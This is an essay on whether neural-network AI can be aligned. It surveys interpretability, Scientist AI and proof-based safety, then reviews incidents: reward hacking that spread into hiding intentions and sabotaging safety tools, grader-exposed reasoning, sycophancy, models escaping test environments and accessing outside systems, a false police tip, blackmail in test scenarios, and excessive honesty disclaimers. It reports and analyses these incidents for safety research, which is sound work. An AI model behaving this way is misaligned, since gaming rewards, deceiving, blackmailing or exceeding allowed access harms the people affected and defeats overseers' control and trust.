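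Byrnes's example is an AI that starts out trying to do what its overseer would want. As it learns more about people and the world, its idea of "what the overseer would want" changes, and at some point it may no longer match anything the overseer would accept. Byrnes claims only that nobody can rule this out. Developers might confine or supervise the AI instead of solving the problem, but if these restrictions worked by making it less capable, someone would be tempted to remove them.

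He lists four conditions that would make it especially hard for people to agree not to use such a design. Large neural networks meet some of these conditions more fully than others.

| Byrnes's condition | Large neural networks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running the AI takes little work, for example because the code is public and ordinary hardware is enough | Partly true: anyone can download some capable models, but training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars |
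| The arguments that the design is unsafe are complex and uncertain | True: experts who have studied them for years still disagree |
| Nobody has an easy, low-risk way to check whether a proposed fix works | Largely true: developers can test a fix on current models, but it may only delay the problem until a later one |
| A safer design doesn't exist, or needs many years and new insights | Probably true: no alternative matches the leading models' range of abilities |

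Byrnes thinks that if all four held, preventing people from using the design would be hopeless. Many people would be able to run it, some would believe they had made it safe, and critics could not prove them wrong. Even a series of worsening accidents might not stop them, because some would see a better AI as the only way to control the earlier AIs. A commenter on his essay suggested that accidents might lead to a ban like those on human cloning and biological weapons. Byrnes replied that people gain little from cloning someone in secret, whereas whoever made AGI safe could expect enormous wealth and power. He added that as many as eight countries may have secret biological weapons programmes despite the ban.

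The four conditions concern whether people could abandon an unsafe design, and are not evidence that neural networks are unsafe. Byrnes concludes from them that people should compare designs early, while changing course is still feasible.

### The case for working with known techniques

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, has long argued for trying to align what he calls "prosaic" AI, which people build by scaling up familiar techniques without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If AGI arrives this way, researchers who waited for a better theory would have no solution ready. The argument is about which research is useful, so one could accept it and still regard neural networks as the more dangerous method.

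Christiano also gives a reason to think learned systems can be safe. In a debate with Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argues that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures". He would first train weak systems without the pressures that cause trouble. Many copies of such a system could divide up a question too hard for any one of them, and developers could then train a new system on the group's answers. They would repeat the process to build a very capable system while avoiding harmful pressures at each step. Yudkowsky doubted that many not-very-bright systems could produce deep understanding together unless they were in effect running an intelligent program that none of them understood. In that case, the safety of each system would be little evidence that the whole was safe.

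If Christiano is right about the cause, much depends on which pressures developers choose to apply within the mainstream method. But one of those pressures is rewarding a model for finishing tasks, and developers now rely on it heavily. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects models by default to want high scores in training and to carry that aim into the real world. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects fixing flaws in the scoring to help with the next few generations of models. Yet Christiano, the researcher most associated with aligning known techniques, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they take over more of the research.

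The behaviour of current models is more encouraging. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would want, though he thinks it would be close. Even so, he is still very worried about future models.

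One plausible reason for this good behaviour is that the models first learned from human writing. A program that learns only from reward, like the agent that chased a coin, starts with no information about what people value, so its developers must express everything they care about through the reward. A language model is trained on countless promises, apologies, quarrels and court judgments before anyone rewards it for a task. Developers can build on what it learned from them, so if they ask it to tidy a room, they don't need a separate penalty for breaking each object in it.

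According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a model's abilities grow fairly gradually during training, so developers could pause once it understood human values reasonably well but was not yet superhuman, and align it then. In the essay's view, this gradual growth would probably end once a system starts to direct its own learning.

The safety advantage of learning from human text is real but limited. A model that has learned what people value has also learned how they deceive each other, and it does not necessarily adopt the values it can describe. Reward training may also weaken habits learned from human text if dishonest behaviour scores better. The advantage is therefore greatest over systems that learn from reward alone, and developers may lose some of it as they add more reward training.

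### How readable are single neurons?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe developers as having "almost zero understanding" of what goes on inside their models. Research in 2026 has made that description less accurate.

Each neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, which shows how strongly it is responding. Early researchers hoped each neuron would represent one idea, but they found many "polysemantic" neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more ideas than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Researchers then trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these ideas into "features". Astral Codex Ten's *God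 Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how this looked like a breakthrough in 2023 but was a disappointment by 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the neurons were mostly readable all along. He had helped discover a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He attributes many other odd mixtures to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

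Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, with different tools and standards. A fairer comparison is his re-examination of that model, which found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. As Cammarata acknowledges, all these figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether researchers include weak activations.

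Other work supports the general direction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to account for a model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. They found a neuron adding two unrelated ideas at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responded to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it promoted the name "John" in both cases.

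Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model each time it ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing those passages from closely related text would be harder. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

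These methods already have some uses in safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by fine-tuning. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the job. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied only on the model's answers could easily have missed this.

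Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is less impressed. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and that the essay doesn't significantly change the overall picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete reading. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and about 47 billion possible pairs, and a real plan would probably involve many more than two neurons. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, similarly describes the findings as important but not a sign that interpretability is close to solved. The findings also come mainly from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*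 (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading developers knows how well the techniques work on those developers' private designs, though some should transfer.

The findings weaken the claim that neural networks are impossible to understand. They help most with finding a particular problem, since an auditor can learn something useful from one suspicious mechanism without understanding the rest of the network. Showing that a network has no dangerous aim is much harder, because the auditor would have to understand everything that could contribute to one.

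### An AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who led the *International AI Safety Report*, doubts that people will ever fully interpret these networks. In an October 2024 talk, quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, he puts more hope in AI whose reasoning divides into parts that people can interpret. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, sets out such a design, called Scientist AI.

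Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and assigns each one a probability. An inference engine uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system is meant to have no goals in the world and take no actions. It would also learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. An ordinary language model trained on text that repeats "this pill cures cancer" a thousand times becomes more likely to write the same thing. Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that people make the claim, and estimate separately whether the claim is true.

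One use is as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, the system estimates the chance of harm from action *a*, given the data *D*, by averaging over its theories *T*:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T)

Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to one theory and 10% to a rival. The first predicts a 0.1% chance that an action will cause harm, and the rival predicts 30%. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the risk under the more likely theory is below that limit. Considering several theories makes the system cautious when it is unsure which is right.

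An AI without goals would have no motive to resist its developers, which makes the design attractive. But someone could turn it into an agent using a very simple scaffold. This program would query the AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and repeat. The developers would have to prevent this by controlling access, so the method's safety would depend partly on careful release.

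The guardrail would also face an opponent that searches for its mistakes. If it wrongly approved one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that considered a million harmful actions would find about 100 that the guardrail would approve. Bengio and his co-authors expect more computing power to bring the system's estimates closer to the correct probabilities. That may reduce such errors on average, but the estimates would still come from a large neural network, and an agent would search for the errors that remained.

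Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. As of 2026 the idea remains a research programme, while frontier developers compete to make their models better at taking actions. Such alternatives receive a small share of the funding because of research momentum.

### Systems that come with a proof

A more ambitious proposal would make developers prove that an AI is safe before they let it act. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describe a family of designs with three components:

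- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what people are unsure about
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power stations, the lines, the weather and the range of likely demand. The specification might require that the frequency stay within safe limits and that no line overload. The verifier would have to prove that, under every set of conditions in the world model, the chance of breaking these rules was below some small number, *ε*. If it couldn't, a simpler controller with its own proof of meeting the specification would run the grid instead.

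People don't need to understand how the neural network produces a plan, as long as the plan comes with a valid proof. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. The main attraction of the approach is that it avoids the question of what the network's goals really are.

The guarantee is only as good as the other two components, however. Harm can happen if the AI breaks the specification even though the world model is adequate, if the world model is wrong, or if the AI obeys a specification that permits something harmful. Let *δ* be the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and *σ* the chance of harm that the specification permits. The total chance of harm is then at most the sum of the three:

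P(harm) ≤ ε + δ + σ

If the proof limits *ε* to one in a million, but *δ* is 1% and *σ* is 2%, the overall limit is still slightly above 3%, and lowering the limit on *ε* a thousandfold would barely change it.

Engineers may be able to make *δ* and *σ* small for an electricity grid, since they know the physics and largely agree on what counts as failure. A general assistant can affect its users' health, money and opinions, and no one has a reliable mathematical model of all those effects. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led on this approach. By 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose AI with such a guarantee.

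### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, cost was a strong objection to proving software correct. Around 2009, a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, did what its specification required. The program had only about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. At that rate, no company could have afforded to prove much about a program with millions of lines.

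AI has largely removed this objection to the proof itself. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof's version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean's checker is a fairly small program, so people can rely on the result without trusting the AI or reading every line. In an advertisement accompanying Patel's interview, the trading firm Jane Street says that formal methods were not worth the cost until coding agents made them easier to apply, and that it is now hiring engineers for the work.

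Proofs that take little effort to produce make *ε* in the inequality easier to reduce, but they do much less about *δ* and *σ*. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state, and mathematicians have agreed on what it means for more than a century. No comparable sentence exists for "this AI will not seriously harm anyone". A specification for a hospital system might require that no patient receives more than a safe dose of a drug, and a system that gives nobody any medicine would satisfy it. The developers could add a rule about treating patients, but they would then have to define adequate treatment, and a capable AI searching for provable plans might exploit whatever they left out, which would be reward hacking even though the proof was valid.

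AI can also help write specifications and look for loopholes in them, but people still have to decide whether a specification captures what they want. They can leave 76,000 lines of proof to the checker, but they would have to read and understand a 76,000-line specification of acceptable behaviour themselves. If they approved it on an AI's recommendation, they would again be trusting the AI at the most important point.

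Narrower specifications are much easier to write. A developer can state exactly that an agent must never write outside one folder, or never send a payment without a person's approval. When proofs take little effort to produce, it is practical to prove that a scaffold enforces such rules. A team could build this scaffold around an ordinary neural network, gaining some of the alternative's safety while keeping the mainstream method. The proof would not rule out the agent persuading the person to approve a payment.

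## What do known training and release mistakes show?

A mistake in ordinary software usually makes the program work badly, but a mistake in training might also give a neural network harmful aims. If so, careful engineering would affect alignment as well as reliability. Researchers have tested this by making training mistakes on purpose, and developers have described several they made by accident.

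### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat at programming tasks, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented articles and blog posts. One trick made a program quit with a code that means "success" before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks where the tricks worked, taken from Claude's development.

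The model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked. One was to stop the model from cheating during training. Another was to make its safety training more varied, since training on ordinary chat alone made it behave well in chat but not as an agent. The third was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer spreads to other behaviour. This helps developers who expect to miss some flawed tasks, because it doesn't depend on finding them all.

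Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (adjustable weights). When the instructions described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs.

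Cheating led to other misalignment less consistently than it had at Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's misalignment rate over six tests. Among models that had only read about the tricks in training, the highest average was 12.8%. Nearly all of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. In a further set of runs, caused by a misconfiguration, the largest model became less misaligned. Two models had already become more misaligned after reading the invented articles, before any reinforcement learning, so cheating was not the only cause in those cases.

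As a precaution, developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from its starting point. The models trained with this penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the task. They also scored as less misaligned, so a developer might have concluded that the penalty had made them safer.

Anthropic later ran a test closer to a real accident, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real practice environments, which are sets of tasks with their scoring. Models had exploited flaws in some of these environments during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get a better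 score. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons because a grader seemed likely to reward it.

Before this training, the same model behaved less badly in the cybersecurity simulations, as did Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is the best evidence that a defect in the training process can cause harmful behaviour. But the test used only flawed environments, so it shows what could happen without quality control and is weak evidence about the effect of the few flaws that a careful developer misses. The model also appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader, where cheating would have gained it nothing, so an auditor who ran only such tests could have approved it.

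The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, and these experiments support that view. An engineer can repair a flawed scoring script in minutes, but a model that has already trained on it may have changed in ways the repair doesn't undo.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Training can have similar effects without any cheating. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6%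 on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

Comparison models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. The effect therefore seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the programmer's intentions. A developer who scanned the training data only for faulty code couldn't distinguish the harmful set from the harmless one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, so a developer can't assume that a dataset that is harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

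Later researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music. They mostly reused the original tests, which makes their figures hard to compare. A misalignment rate can change with the choice of questions, the AI model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. It can also include answers that are bad because fine-tuning made the model less competent.

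In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then used about 3,200 test items to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous activities. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, and measured competence separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers.

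The comparison models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the bad answers caused the problem rather than fine-tuning alone. Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A developer who relied on one overall score could miss a sharp rise in deception if another fault had become rarer. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

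### How a narrow lesson could spread

The leading explanation is that bad training examples strengthen a "persona" that the model already contains. It works in four steps:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, including liars and fictional villains. It predicts better if it keeps track of what kind of person is speaking, and it does this in much the same way whatever the subject.
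2. Post-training makes a helpful assistant the usual speaker, but the model keeps its ability to represent the others.
3. A developer then trains the model on bad answers. A reckless or malicious speaker would be more likely to give every one of them, so strengthening that persona reduces the model's errors on all the examples at once.
4. The model uses the same persona on other subjects, so its answers there change too.

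Several groups have found evidence for this inside models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

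Nadaf tested the explanation by locating a persona-like pattern in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, and that alone may explain the drop in misaligned answers.

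Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 questions were to the harmful training data. The more similar a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the "evilness" of the answer averaged −0.73. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern.

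Li and colleagues also rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. On average, this roughly halved the misalignment a dataset caused. In one model, removing the internal pattern associated with insecure code made misalignment from bad medical advice worse, which is hard to explain if both kinds of misalignment come from one general persona. The AI judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.6), so the exact figures are uncertain.

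Even the security-course comparison may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the security-course version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original result.

Developers can act before researchers settle which explanation is right. If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could estimate before training which users' questions a bad dataset would affect most. If the persona explanation is right, a developer could watch for the relevant features during training. Both explanations imply that a small amount of bad data can harm a model's behavior on very different subjects, and that checking the data is part of alignment work.

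### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

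OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but managers decided to release it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model with goals clearly different from the ones the company wanted.

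OpenAI recognised the problem within two days. On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numerical results looked good. OpenAI could recover quickly because users noticed the fault and the model ran on the company's servers.

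### An old instruction in Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction accidentally included in the system prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The company said the underlying model was not the cause.

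Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The company paused Grok's replies the following evening. It later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI's account may be incomplete. Over the preceding holiday weekend, PolitiFact reports, the company had deliberately told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If those instructions contributed, the failure was partly a bad design decision. In either case, a few hours of testing the complete system on hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem, and changing some text was enough to repair it.

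### When graders could read the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the scoring procedure also has access to it, training may reward reasoning that looks good, and the model may learn to leave out plans that would lower its score. This mistake is especially serious because it can make the chain of thought less reliable for finding other mistakes.

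Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases in which a model's reasoning was exposed to the scoring used in training. With Claude Opus 4, staff seem to have been unclear about whether they wanted to prevent this. A technical error later exposed a very small share of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, and a separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The second error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed while Anthropic trained several models.

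Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, thinks a few hours' work could have revealed the larger error, for instance by inspecting the scoring procedure's inputs in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same sample would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one. Simple spot checks are therefore very good at catching common errors but will usually miss rare ones, which may still matter if they occur at an influential point in training.

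Anthropic traced the larger error to misconfigurations in the software that runs its practice environments. The company says that by the spring of 2026, staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks. It also found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms.

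OpenAI made a similar mistake with several recent models, and discovered it by building a system that searches old training runs for reasoning exposed to graders. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no clear difference in their scores. A measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning also stayed roughly constant.

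Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees that the damage was probably small, but explains why OpenAI's tests can't rule out a narrow effect. Suppose the model revealed an ambition for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. The model might learn to stop mentioning the ambition while every average stayed the same. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to suppress such evidence.

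### Agents that worked around obstacles

Anthropic caught another training mistake much sooner. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments. Bowman's plan relies on this kind of repeated repair, which worked here because staff could see the model's odd habit.

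Other behaviour became known only after models had reached real systems. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had also been misaligned. They tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which suggests that later training helped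 but did not solve the problem.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release. Its investigators searched the training data for the source of the biased reasoning but found no definitive cause. They found that adding more alignment training reduced it.

Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. The first three it found dated back as far as April, and the review that found them began on 23 July. The fourth happened in January, but the first search missed it and staff found it only in August. The company had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly. It now uses several safeguards, including stronger isolation and monitors that can stop a running test.

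In October Anthropic reported a wider set of unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to government agencies. Models submitted forms when they should have stopped, and got around fees and technical limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company attributed most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when a model could not complete a task as instructed, it looked for a way around the restriction.

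In the best-known case, on 18 July, a model practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

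Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests and moved some of them offline. It also added monitors. The Russian-language article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that they blocked all the reported actions when the company tested them on those cases, but this is a weak test of how they would handle new kinds of workaround. Staff are reviewing the training environments to make sure they don't reward models for getting around restrictions, which may do more to address the cause.

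### A failure without an obvious mistake

Some harmful behaviour may come from training that followed accepted practice. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. This fits the villain stories that Vetter and colleagues found, although they studied other models.

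Post-training should have removed the behaviour but did not. Anthropic says nearly all its alignment training at the time was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. When researchers repeated a smaller version of the training on another model, the rate of bad behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. Anthropic has since changed its training, and says newer models no longer show the behaviour.

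The developers had kept using a method that worked until people began using models differently. No one had written faulty code or rewarded blackmail. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found the same gap between chat and agent behavior in their experiment, so a developer who relied on chat training alone today would be making a known mistake.

### Which failures could engineers have prevented?

The incidents fall into three broad classes, though some belong to more than one. In the first, an ordinary software error makes a system run differently from how its developers planned. In the second, a wrong training signal rewards behaviour they don't want. In the third, investigators can't identify a mistake, or can identify one only with knowledge nobody had at the time.

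| Incident | Class | Could better engineering have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist posts | Software error, by xAI's account | Yes, by testing the complete system before the update |
| Reasoning exposed to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI | Software errors that created a wrong training signal, plus unclear priorities in one case | Mostly, by checking samples of what graders received |
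| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Wrong training signal | Probably, with a sycophancy test that could block the release |
| Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer | Wrong training signal | Perhaps not, but monitoring limited it to three days of training |
| Unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests | Software error, plus misalignment with no definitive cause | Isolation would have prevented the access, but not the misalignment |
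| Unintended actions on websites | Probably a wrong training signal, plus loose test instructions | Many of the actions, by keeping tests offline; the tendency is harder to remove |
| Blackmail in test scenarios | No identifiable mistake at the time | Probably not before anyone knew that chat training was insufficient |

Familiar engineering methods would have prevented most of the software errors with little effort. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch environments with exposed reasoning fairly reliably would have taken one person a few weeks.

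Wrong training signals are harder to eliminate. A reviewer can confirm that a scoring script runs as its author intended, but must also imagine how a capable model might exploit it. Better engineering can reduce the number of flawed tasks and the time a model spends on them. The experiment with 80 flawed environments suggests this reduction matters a great deal, although Anthropic's quality control still let some flaws through.

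Careful work protects least when nobody yet knows what would count as a mistake. It can still limit the damage, as proper isolation would have done in the cybersecurity tests, and help researchers explain what happened.

Monitoring can't fully make up for that lack of knowledge. When Anthropic tried one new set of monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed it because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

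### Why the public record is uneven

Most of these incidents come from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its failures. This doesn't show that Anthropic makes the most mistakes, because outsiders can't count the errors of a developer that says nothing about its training. Redwood Research praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for disclosing the exposed reasoning. OpenAI also shared a draft of its account with the reviewer and added information in response to questions.

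Developers also find more problems when they search harder. After the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other cases as severe, which is useful evidence about its own models. A developer that kept no transcripts could not have searched this way and might have reported no incidents.

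## Do better-resourced developers release safer systems?

Developers disclose their failures unevenly, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to who works most carefully. Outsiders can compare developers more fairly by running the same tests on their models. These tests measure how a finished model behaves, which depends on the developer's care but also on the model's abilities and any filters around it.

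### American and Chinese models

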